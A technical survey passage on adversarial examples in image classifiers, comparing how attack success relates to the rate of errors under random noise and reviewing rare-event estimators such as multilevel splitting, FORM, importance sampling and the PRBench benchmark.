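Rossolini's scores don't show whether an adversarial example is an isolated point or part of a large region of errors. Several groups have tried to measure such regions. A region can be large because it extends far from the adversarial example, or because it contains a substantial share of all perturbations of a given size. In thousands of dimensions, a region can extend very far and still contain almost none of the possible perturbations.

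### A wide cone that noise almost never enters

The perturbations with Euclidean length r form a sphere around the clean image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on every perturbation of this length whose direction is within 60 degrees of the attack's. These errors form a wide cone around the attack's direction that includes every point on the sphere closer to the adversarial example than the clean image is.

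The share of all directions that lie within an angle α of a fixed direction, for α up to 90 degrees, is

½ · I(sin²α; (D − 1)/2, ½),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistics software can compute. For D = 3,072 this gives:

| Angle from the cone's axis to its edge | Share of all directions |
| --- | --- |
| 89° | 17% |
| 87° | 0.2% |
| 85° | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 80° | 1.6 × 10⁻²² |
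| 60° | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |

Random noise would therefore practically never land in the 60-degree cone. On ImageNet, even an 89-degree cone contains only about 6 of every trillion directions. So even if we knew whether adversarial examples sit in small pockets or in broad subspaces, we wouldn't know how often noise causes errors.

### Noise added to the adversarial image

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added noise to adversarial images and checked whether they kept their wrong labels, to test whether such images are isolated. They thought isolated images would "deserve much less worry" than ones that fill large, compact regions. For each of three classifiers, they made 125 adversarial images by searching for the smallest change that produced a randomly chosen wrong label. Two of the classifiers were for MNIST digits, and the third was OverFeat, an ImageNet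 network from 2013. At each noise strength, they made 100 noisy copies of every adversarial image and of its original, using Gaussian noise with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation.

The adversarial images were not isolated, since removing the wrong label completely took noise considerably stronger than the attack, especially on ImageNet. The clean images were much more stable. With noise about as strong as the attack, nearly every ImageNet image either kept its label in all 100 trials or lost it in all of them.

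A single flat boundary could produce this kind of persistence. Suppose an attack on an ImageNet image overshoots a flat boundary by 1% of the attack's length. Adding random noise as long as the attack to the adversarial image typically moves it only 0.26% of that length towards or away from the boundary, so about 99.99% of the noisy copies stay adversarial. Adding such noise to the clean image would practically never cause an error. The persistence rate depends on how far the attack overshot the boundary, so it doesn't measure the perturbation risk, which depends on the clean image's distance from the boundary.

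Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, studied how noise changes a network's scores rather than its labels. Let f_y be the score of the predicted class and f_z that of another class. For noise η, they computed

[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)],

which is positive when noise moves the scores towards class z. They averaged this over many noise draws and standardised it against the usual value for clean images. If the result exceeded a threshold for any class z, they flagged the image as adversarial.

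When noise was added to adversarial images, the scores tended to drift back towards the true class. At low and moderate noise levels, the true class gained probability faster than any other class the network had rejected. On average it never became the most probable class, so adding noise did not generally restore the correct label, but it did make the attack detectable. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, a test for this drift flagged 99.1% of PGD examples and 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6% of PGD examples and at most 1.9% of clean images.

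The drift is evidence against flat boundaries, because noise with zero mean would leave the average score difference unchanged in a linear classifier. Roth and colleagues also found that their adversarial images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than the clean images were, at 0.37 compared with 0.27 in ℓ2. If the boundaries were flat, this extra distance should have made the adversarial images more stable. Roth and colleagues concluded that the true class surrounds an adversarial example on most sides, leaving a cone-shaped region of errors.

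### Attacks designed to survive disturbance

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, showed that this fragility depends on the attack. They recorded the average scores that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 gave to ordinary images of each class, with and without noise. Their attack then searched for a perturbation, within the usual limit of 8/255, that made the image's scores match the target class's averages both with and without noise. More than 99% of the attacks fooled the network.

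At thresholds that flagged 5% of clean images, Roth and colleagues' test flagged at most 2.2% of the new examples. At one noise level, it had flagged 99.9% of examples from a conventional attack. The new examples were almost as stable under noise as clean images and had no cone of the kind Roth and colleagues described. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a detector on the new examples. It caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed at that detector cut the detection rate to 1.7%. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), another group also defeated the original test, using PGD with a custom objective.

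Both kinds of adversarial example came from the same network under the same size limit, so persistence can't measure the perturbation risk, which doesn't depend on the attack. A conventional attack can stop at a fragile point even if stable errors exist elsewhere within the limit.

More recent measurements show how large the difference between attacks can be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, made targeted attacks on ImageNet images with a limit of 16/255 and then slightly altered the results. Most of the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time before the alteration. The table shows how often ResNet-34 still gave the attacker's chosen label afterwards:

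| Attack | Mild blur | JPEG compression | Rotation by 10° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.3% | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.1% | 87.5% | 16.7% |
| PGD averaged over random disturbances | 91.7% | 100% | 40.3% |
| IGSA | 97.2% | 100% | 75.0% |

Zhang and colleagues propose an attack called IGSA. At each step, it draws random disturbances, shifts each one in the direction that most weakens the attack, and adjusts the image to withstand them. PGD was also fragile on the other two networks, where blur reduced its success rates to 8.3% and 9.3%.

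An image that loses the attacker's target label may get another wrong label, so counting every lost target label as a corrected error would make these figures exaggerate how fragile adversarial examples are. When any wrong label counted as success, PGD examples still fooled the three networks between 67% and 79% of the time, even after a much stronger blur. The blur itself may have caused some of these errors, since a strong blur can also make a network misclassify a clean image.

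Blur also differs from random noise because it averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of a fine adversarial pattern, while independent noise leaves the pattern in place and adds to it. We therefore can't use the blur results to work out how far errors extend in random directions, let alone how often noise added to the clean image would produce those errors.

### How many directions fail

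In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of a fixed length fool a network on the same image. Their method constructs as many perpendicular directions as possible that all make the same acute angle with the gradient.

On a fully connected MNIST network, the search found an average of 44 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images, using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 5. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. On a convolutional network, it found an average of 15, about two of which also fooled a second network. The counts depend heavily on the search method. Another method found fewer than three directions on the fully connected network, so even the higher counts may be too low.

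Many failing directions don't require many failure regions. Suppose the boundary is flat and at distance d. A perturbation of length r crosses it if the cosine between its direction and the straight line to the boundary is at least d/r. For any set of perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1. The largest possible number of failing directions is therefore about

k = (r/d)²,

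up to a maximum of D. This is a version of a lemma that Tramèr and colleagues proved. Substituting it into the half-space formula gives a perturbation risk of

ρ ≈ Φ(−√(D/k)).

For MNIST, where D = 784, 44 directions correspond to a risk of about 1 in 80,000, and 15 directions to about 3 in 10 trillion. On CIFAR-10, 44 directions would imply a risk of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. In this model, the number of directions is only another way to express the distance to the boundary. If the boundary isn't flat, the number alone doesn't determine the risk.

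Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations from the space that their directions span, and 99% of these fooled the fully connected network. This is not an error rate for ordinary noise. If the boundary is a single flat surface, a perturbation and its opposite can't both cross it, so draws that were equally likely to point either way would succeed at most half the time. The draws were probably mixtures of the directions with positive weights, which all lean towards the gradient, or else the network had errors on several sides of the image. The boundary was further away in random directions from the whole input space than in the direction of an image from another class.

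A newer study counts dimensions across the whole of image space instead of around one image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They started from images of pure random noise and followed the gradient until the network was that confident. To measure the dimension of the resulting set, they used the participation ratio,

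(Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²,

where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. It equals D if the samples vary equally in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528. Across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions tended to be more accurate under attack.

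Salvatore and colleagues infer that such a set "fills up nearly all of image space", but a high dimension doesn't imply a large volume: even a tiny ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions. A network can't be more than 90% confident in two classes at once, so the ten CIFAR-10 sets don't overlap, and on average each can fill at most 10% of image space. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average is at most 0.1%. The finding suggests that a gradient search can reach any class from almost anywhere, which helps explain why attacks succeed, but it doesn't give the probability that noise around a real photograph causes an error.

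### Searches confined to random regions

If errors are common, an attack should be able to find one by searching only a small, randomly chosen part of the space. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random subset of an image's pixel values. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the success rate fell substantially only when the subset was smaller than about 10% of all values. When PGD could change m of the D values under an ℓ2 limit of ε, its success depended on ε · √(m/D), as the theory for random subspaces predicts. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it depended on ε · m/D, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the values would need a limit 100 times as large to succeed as often.

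Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, turned this idea into a measure called adversarial sparsity. For ℓ2 attacks, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction u.
2. Run PGD on perturbations of length ε whose direction is within an angle α of u.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest α at which PGD succeeds.
4. Repeat this for 100 random directions and average the angles, in radians.

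For ℓ∞ attacks, Olivier and Raj first move every pixel value up or down by ε at random. They then put the values in a random order and find how many of them the attacker must control for the attack to succeed. In both norms, higher sparsity means adversarial examples are harder to find from a random starting point.

Networks with the same accuracy under attack can differ considerably in sparsity. These are results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255:

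| Network | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity (out of 3,072) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 57 |
| The same, with JPEG compression of its inputs | 0% | 81 |
| ResNet-18 trained on patchworks of several images | 0% | 105 |
| ResNet-18, a newer form of adversarial training | 57.5% | 209 |
| WideResNet-34, adversarially trained | 57.5% | 230 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained with PGD | 47.2% | 277 |

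An attacker who controls 57 values, less than 2% of the total, can thus fool the ordinary network even when all the other changes are random. JPEG compression and patchwork training make this harder, but the difference doesn't show up in accuracy under attack, which is 0% in all three cases.

The last row looks odd because the network with the highest sparsity is the least accurate of the three adversarially trained ones. Sparsity is averaged only over images on which an attack still succeeds. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training protects the images that already had few adversarial perturbations, so these drop out of the average and leave images with lower sparsity. The averages for different adversarially trained networks therefore cover different sets of images.

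Sparsity is closer to a measure of abundance than persistence or the number of directions, but it still involves a search. Olivier and Raj chose this approach because the set of adversarial examples within an ℓ2 ball is "way too small to be estimated with rejection sampling", that is, by drawing random perturbations and counting the errors. They acknowledge that sparsity reflects the size of this set only if the errors are spread evenly enough. Some invented cases show how much the arrangement matters. The table gives the ℓ∞ sparsity and the error rate under random-sign noise for an image with 3,072 values:

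| Which perturbations cause errors | Sparsity | Error rate under noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few, scattered at random | 57 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| All those beyond a flat boundary, if every value matters equally | 57 | about 18% |
| All those that brighten one particular value | 768 | 50% |

The last case adapts an example from Olivier and Raj. Half of all random perturbations cause an error without the attacker controlling any values. In the other half, the attacker must gain control of one particular value, which takes 1,536 attempts on average. The image's sparsity is nearly three times the highest in the table of real networks, even though random noise fools the classifier half the time.

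If the boundary were flat, sparsity in ℓ2 would determine the perturbation risk. A random direction u is almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary, so the search would have to turn by an angle whose sine is d/ε, where d is the distance to the boundary. At ε = 0.5, Olivier and Raj measured an average sparsity of 0.180 for the ordinary ResNet-18, which would put the boundary at a distance of 0.09, and 0.553 for the PGD-trained ResNet-18. If these were the values for individual images, their perturbation risks at that magnitude would be about 10⁻²³ and 10⁻²¹⁷, both too small for noise tests to tell the images apart.

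The average also doesn't show which images contribute most to errors under noise. On the ordinary network, sparsity had a standard deviation of 0.144 across images. If the boundary were flat, an image one standard deviation below the average would have a perturbation risk of about 2%. A small group of such images could account for nearly all of the errors under noise but barely change the average sparsity.

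## Estimating rare noise failures, with and without an attack

Random sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. If a tester draws n random perturbations of an image with perturbation risk ρ and counts the errors, the relative standard error of the estimate is

√((1 − ρ) / (nρ)).

Estimating ρ with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/ρ draws per image. For a risk of one in a million, that is 10⁸ draws, about 33 times as many as a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. For a risk of one in a trillion, it is 10¹⁴ draws.

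Some methods estimate rare noise failures with less computation and without using an attack. Others start from an adversarial example and work out how much of the noise distribution lies beyond it. If the second approach works, an attack does provide information about rare noise failures, though not through its success rate.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission, turns one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They use a score s, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The classifier is right when s is negative and wrong when s reaches 0. The method works as follows:

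1. Draw N random perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set a level L that the top 10% of them reach.
3. Discard the other 90% and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
4. Move every copy by M small random steps. For uniform noise, reject any step that leaves the ball or takes s below L.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the moved copies until L reaches 0, then record the share of perturbations that cause an error.

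The estimate is the product of each round's surviving share. Six rounds with a share of 10% each give an estimate of one in a million. If an image has no failures, L never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and return an estimate of zero.

Webb and colleagues often used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. With these settings, splitting takes about 50 million runs of the network to estimate a risk of one in a million. If the moved copies were independent of one another, the relative error would be about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 190 million runs to match that error. The difference is modest at this risk but grows quickly as the risk falls. For a risk of one in a trillion, splitting takes about 110 million runs and plain sampling about 10¹⁴.

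The first test used a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for the network and established that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed the eight rarest violations. It also took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

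Webb and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers by adding uniform ℓ∞ noise to ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Splitting and plain sampling agreed closely wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure with 5 billion draws. Splitting needed more steps per round on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reach the same accuracy. The methods also agreed on a much larger DenseNet, with about two million parameters, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Each estimate for that network took 5 to 15 minutes with splitting and about an hour with plain sampling. The smallest estimates remain unconfirmed because plain sampling could not measure failures that rare.

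Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network while it was trained to resist every change of up to 0.1 per pixel value. On 50 test images, the risk of failure fell under noise of up to ±0.2, but under noise of up to ±0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. Testing only with changes of up to 0.1, the limit used in training, would have missed that increase.

### Faster estimators that use the gradient

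Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the risk is below an acceptable level. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a hypothesis test for this question. They proved guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, and the test needed few runs even on large networks.

Splitting makes its random steps blindly, although backpropagation can show which changes bring an image closer to an error. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), the same researchers use this information. They replace the sharp levels with a gradual preference for perturbations near an error. Let V be the amount by which the score s falls short of 0, with V = 0 for every error. At each stage, the method samples perturbations in proportion to

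(density under the noise) × e^(−tV).

At t = 0 this distribution is ordinary noise, and as t grows, it approaches noise restricted to the failure region. The gradient of V guides each step, while some randomness and an accept-or-reject rule keep the samples following this distribution. Multiplying the average changes in weight between stages gives the risk.

Tit and colleagues compared four versions, two with gradients and two without, one of which was Webb and colleagues' method. They counted each gradient as two runs of the network. On a linear classifier with a known risk of one in a million, the gradient versions were more accurate for a given number of runs, but this advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. When the risk was one in a trillion, the gradient versions were clearly better at every number of runs.

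On an MNIST network with noise of up to ±0.15, Webb and colleagues' older method needed at least 500 steps per stage to reach the reference value, while the gradient method needed 10. With fewer than 500 steps, the older method's estimates were much too low. The reference value came from a long run of the gradient method, so the comparison is good evidence that the gradient method converges faster, but it doesn't independently check the final estimate.

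The ImageNet trial was small, with one image for each of two networks. For a ResNet-18 with noise of up to ±0.01, Webb and colleagues' method estimated zero risk even at its largest settings, whereas the gradient versions found failures. A zero from splitting can mean that the samples got stuck before reaching a failure, so it doesn't give the upper bound of about 3/T that a tester gets from T plain draws without a failure.

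Tit and colleagues note that rare-event methods tend to underestimate the probability of failure. An estimator can be right on average but too low in most runs if a few runs give very high values. In a safety assessment, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

A newer estimator, *SCARCE* (2026), has also been compared with splitting on MNIST, using a million plain draws per image as the reference. The reference has a relative error of 10% for a risk of one in 10,000 but 100% for a risk of one in a million, so it is too imprecise to determine which method is more accurate for the rarest failures.

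All of these estimates also depend on the noise distribution the tester assumes, and testers rarely know the real one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore learns a deliberately unfavourable distribution and measures the risk under it.

### The nearest failure point in structural engineering

Structural engineers have long estimated small failure probabilities from a single point. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes the first-order reliability method (FORM) as a standard solution in their field, mainly because it is cheap. An engineer expresses all the uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, as independent standard Gaussian numbers. An optimisation algorithm then finds the failure point closest to the origin, at distance β. Replacing the true failure boundary with a flat one through that point gives

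failure probability ≈ Φ(−β).

For an image classifier under Gaussian noise, this closest point is the smallest ℓ2 adversarial perturbation. The noise is η = σu, where u is a list of D independent standard Gaussian numbers. The density of u is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), so the failing u with the highest density is the shortest. Since ‖η‖ = σ‖u‖, this u also gives the shortest failing perturbation. If that perturbation has length d, then β = d/σ, and FORM gives the half-space formula Φ(−d/σ).

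Engineers call this the most probable failure point because it has the highest probability density of any failure point, but almost all failures under noise occur elsewhere along the boundary.

An attack has to minimise the length of its perturbation to find this point. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is designed to do this. PGD with a fixed limit can stop anywhere in the failure region, so it overstates the distance β if it uses the full limit when a shorter perturbation would also cause a failure. An attack's success rate does not include the distance.

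The noise must also be Gaussian, or the tester must transform it. For uniform noise between −ε and ε, Tit and colleagues turn each Gaussian number u into ε(2Φ(u) − 1). This bends a boundary that was flat in the space of images, so FORM can be wrong even for a linear classifier. Suppose a linear CIFAR-10 classifier gives equal weight to every pixel value and has a risk of one in a million under uniform noise. The closest failure point after the transformation is at β = 3.44, so FORM estimates the risk at about 3 in 10,000, almost 300 times too high.

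According to *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020), Φ(−β) is an upper bound on the failure probability if the failure region is convex, because the whole region then lies beyond the flat boundary. If the region with the correct label is convex instead, the failures include everything beyond the flat boundary and possibly more, so Φ(−β) is a lower bound. FORM and its second-order version, which fits a curved boundary, can fail for nonlinear systems and for systems with several failure regions, according to *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023).

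#### An early prediction of noise errors

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, tried to predict noise errors on MNIST from the smallest adversarial perturbations. They used three linear softmax classifiers, which differed in how strongly training penalised large weights. For each image, they searched along the gradient for the shortest perturbation that changed a correct answer. They then treated the lengths as Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and estimated the share of correct answers that noise would spoil as

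Φ(−μ / √(σ² + s²)).

For the weakest penalty, μ was 0.27 and s was 0.15. Adding the errors made without noise gave these predicted error rates:

| Penalty | Without noise | σ = 0.1, predicted | σ = 0.1, actual | σ = 0.3, predicted | σ = 0.3, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 6.0% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 25.5% | 40.1% |
| Medium | 6.3% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 17.0% | 22.4% |
| Strong | 8.9% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

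The method ranked the classifiers correctly at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.1, it correctly ranked the strongly penalised classifier as less accurate than the medium one, but estimated the gap at 2.7 percentage points when it was actually 0.2. The nearly perfect estimate for the weakly penalised classifier was probably partly luck. A Gaussian curve gives some images a negative distance to the boundary, which adds about 3% to the error rate even without noise.

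The prediction of 25.5% was too low, probably because strong noise often crosses boundaries other than the nearest one. Lyu and colleagues recognised that they had neglected the other directions.

### Reweighting noise drawn near an adversarial example

A tester can avoid assuming a flat boundary by running the classifier on noise centred near the adversarial example. Most of these draws may cause errors, so each error has to count for less. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each error by

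(density under the real noise) / (density under the noise actually drawn).

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used such weights to estimate how often AI agents fail.

An image with a flat boundary at β = 4.75 has a risk of about one in a million. If the tester centres the noise on the nearest failure point, half of the draws cause an error. A draw that extends a distance z from the image towards the boundary has weight exp(β²/2 − βz), which is at most about 1.3 in 100,000 for an error. The expected weight, with correct answers counted as 0, is exactly the original risk, Φ(−β).

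The relative variance of a single draw is

e^(β²) · Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)² − 1,

or about 5.4. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 540 draws, compared with about 10⁸ for plain sampling. The input dimension does not appear in the formula, so the saving would be the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

#### Correcting the directional risk

The same weights can correct the biased noise in Rossolini's measurements, where κ sets how strongly the draws lean towards an attack's direction v. The density of a draw ξ is proportional to exp(−‖ξ‖²/2) under directionless noise and to exp(−‖ξ − κv‖²/2) under N(κv, I). Since v has length 1, dividing the first by the second gives the weight

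exp(κ²/2 − κ⟨v, ξ⟩),

where ⟨v, ξ⟩ is the dot product. Averaging this weight over the draws, and counting 0 for each correct answer, gives an unbiased estimate of the risk at κ = 0. This holds for any κ, any direction v chosen beforehand and any shape of failure region. It also holds if the tester rescales each draw to a fixed size before running the classifier, as long as the weight uses ξ before rescaling.

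An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much. For the image with a risk of one in a million, and v pointing straight at the boundary, the half-space model gives these costs:

| Concentration κ | Share of draws that cause an error | Draws for a 10% relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | One in a million | 98 million |
| 2 | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| 4.75 | 50% | 540 |
| 7 | 99% | 6,400 |
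| 10 | ~100% | 400 million |
| 19.7 | ~100% | about 10⁵¹ |

A κ of 10 already gives worse estimates than plain sampling. The draws land so deep in the failure region that almost none fall near its boundary, and the few that do have enormous weights compared with the rest. At 19.7, Rossolini's reference value for ImageNet, an estimate from 256 draws would typically be below 10⁻⁶⁰, so weighting the published directional scores would not recover the noise risk. A tester would need new draws at a much lower κ, ideally one at which about half of them cause errors.

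The direction matters almost as much. If the cosine between v and the shortest route to the boundary is 0.9, the method needs about 28,000 draws instead of 540, even with the best κ. If the cosine is 0.5, it needs about 17 million. An attack with a 100% success rate may therefore be a poor starting point for this method if its direction is far from that of the shortest route.

#### Tests on image classifiers

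In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) applied this idea to several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used attacks to find the vulnerable regions, then concentrated the random draws there. They compared the results with FORM, its second-order version and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its sampling distribution over several rounds to produce more failures. They concluded that their method estimates reliability accurately and uses draws more efficiently than plain sampling.

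They acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. Dimension makes no difference in the half-space example, but that example assumes a flat boundary and an attack that finds the nearest point exactly. Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also reports that classical reliability methods are difficult to apply to the complex, high-dimensional data of deep learning.

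### When the weights give a misleading answer

#### Failure regions the attack did not find

Suppose nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class on CIFAR-10, lie at β = 4.75 in perpendicular directions. The total risk is about nine in a million. With 540 draws centred on one boundary, the chance that any draw crosses one of the other eight is only about 0.4%. The estimate will therefore almost always be about one in a million, and the missing risk can't be detected from the spread of the weights. In theory the estimator is still unbiased, because extremely rare draws with very large weights raise its average to the true risk.

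A partial remedy is to run a targeted attack for each wrong class, draw noise around all the points found, and weight the samples using the combined distribution. This still misses any region that no attack reaches. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several adjustable samplers that push one another apart so they cover different regions. The method needs neither gradients nor failures found in advance, and produced accurate estimates on difficult engineering problems with several failure regions.

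*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a predictor of failure and samples more often where predicted risk is high. As a related safeguard, an adjustable exponent can make the sampling more even, which reduces the harm to the estimate if the predictor underestimates the risk in a dangerous region. An attack has no such exponent, although a tester can mix some ordinary noise into the draws.

#### Curved boundaries

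Curvature causes larger errors in FORM than in importance sampling, because importance sampling runs the classifier on every draw. Suppose the nearest failure is at β = 4.75, but the boundary curves away slightly in thousands of directions, so that for typical noise it acts like a flat boundary at a distance of 7. FORM estimates the risk at one in a million, while the true risk is about one in a trillion. Importance sampling with noise centred on the nearest failure would still estimate the true risk to within 10% in about 13,500 draws. Stronger curvature makes the nearest failure less representative of the others, so the sampler may need a different centre or many more draws.

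#### Changes in every dimension

Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with the input dimension. This objection is strongest when the sampler changes every coordinate. If a tester draws noise that is only 5% too strong in each pixel value and corrects for it with weights, about 600,000 weighted draws are as informative as one ordinary draw on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the number is about 10²⁸⁴. Shifting the noise in one known direction avoids this problem, but a method that has to learn the strength of the noise in every dimension may still have it. Splitting and the gradient-guided methods avoid such weights by moving towards failures in small stages.

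### Between the average and the maximum loss

Attacks look for the largest loss within a limit, whereas noise tests can measure the average loss. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) connect the two with a single number q. For the loss ℓ under a random perturbation, they define

‖ℓ‖_q = (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q).

At q = 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters. This q is unrelated to the norm that measures perturbation size.

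A value on this scale depends on both how bad failures are and how common they are. Suppose the loss is 10 on one perturbation in a million and 0.01 on all others. The value is about 0.01 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100. The rare failure hardly affects the average, which is the value at q = 1, but it dominates the value at moderately high q.

Plain sampling underestimates ‖ℓ‖_q at high q because it seldom draws the perturbations with the largest losses. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. They raise a parameter t from 0 to q in m equal steps, and at each step sample a perturbation with probability proportional to ℓ^t times its density under the noise. The geometric mean of the m losses estimates ‖ℓ‖_q, because the logarithm of ‖ℓ‖_q equals the average of log ℓ over all these distributions. Where the loss has a gradient, the sampler uses it to find high losses, much as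 Tit and colleagues' method does.

Rice and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise of up to ±0.03 per pixel value. The last column gives the loss under PGD:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

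The adversarially trained network had the highest average loss and by far the lowest loss under attack. Its loss was lower than the ordinary network's by q = 10 and lower than the noise-trained network's by q = 100. The choice of q can therefore change which network looks best. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 1.216, about a quarter of the path-sampling estimate, with the same number of iterations.

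These figures are losses, so they don't directly give the perturbation risk. They can bound it, however. A misclassified image gives its true label a probability of at most one half, so the usual cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. Markov's inequality then gives

ρ ≤ (‖ℓ‖_q / 0.693)^q.

An image with a value of 0.16 at q = 10 would have a risk of at most about 4 in 10 million. The value must be for that image, not an average over a test set, and the bound can fail if the sampler misses high losses and so underestimates the value.

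Rice and colleagues also tried random flips, crops, small changes of scale and rotations of up to 10 degrees. At q = 10, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's loss under these changes was 44% of the highest loss the sampler found, compared with 5% of the PGD loss under pixel noise. The sampler may have missed the true maximum, which would make the 44% too high, but the gap between the two figures is large. Rotations and crops have only a few parameters, so random draws can come close to the worst combination far more often than with thousands of independent pixel changes.

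## Training experiments: whether the two kinds of robustness move together

If a network's accuracy under attack tracks its perturbation risk, training that changes one should also change the other. Researchers can test this by training the same network in several ways and measuring both. Adversarial training is meant to raise accuracy under attack, while training on noisy images is meant to lower perturbation risk. If each method improved only its own target, attack results would be a poor guide to how often noise fools the network.

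### PRBench

The largest comparison of this kind is PRBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025. It covers 229 models, seven datasets, ten network architectures and 13 training methods. The datasets range from MNIST digits to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Except on MNIST, the training methods that used attacks or noise kept each perturbation within 8/255 in ℓ∞.

To test robustness to random noise, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations per test image at each of four ℓ∞ limits: 8/255 (which they round to 0.03), 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. They report the average probabilistic robustness and the share of images whose perturbation risk stays below a threshold. The second measure comes from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022). With a threshold of 1%, an image passes if the classifier correctly labels at least 99 of its 100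 noisy copies. The test is coarse because an image with a true risk of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | At 0.12 | Images with a risk of at most 1% at 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.85 | 0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 |
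| On uniform noise | 94.17 | 0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.90 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 |

Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness. It cut the perturbation risk from 2.36% to 0.37% at 0.03, and from 53% to 5% at 0.12. Noise training cut the risk to 0.88% at 0.03, but AutoAttack still fooled the network on every image. Noise-trained networks had almost no accuracy under attack on any dataset or architecture in PRBench. Sutton and colleagues' noise-trained networks also remained easy to attack.

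The half-space model can explain this asymmetry. On CIFAR-10, it typically gives a noise risk of only 1% when the smallest successful ℓ∞ attack is a thirty-third of the noise limit, so moving the boundary much further away would prevent few additional errors during noise training. To resist attacks up to the full noise limit, the network needs a boundary beyond that limit, which makes noise of the same size practically harmless.

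Adversarial training also didn't close the gap between the error rates under attack and under noise. AutoAttack fooled the adversarially trained network on about 45% of the images it had classified correctly, roughly 120 times the error rate under uniform noise of the same ℓ∞ size. For the standard network, the ratio was 42.

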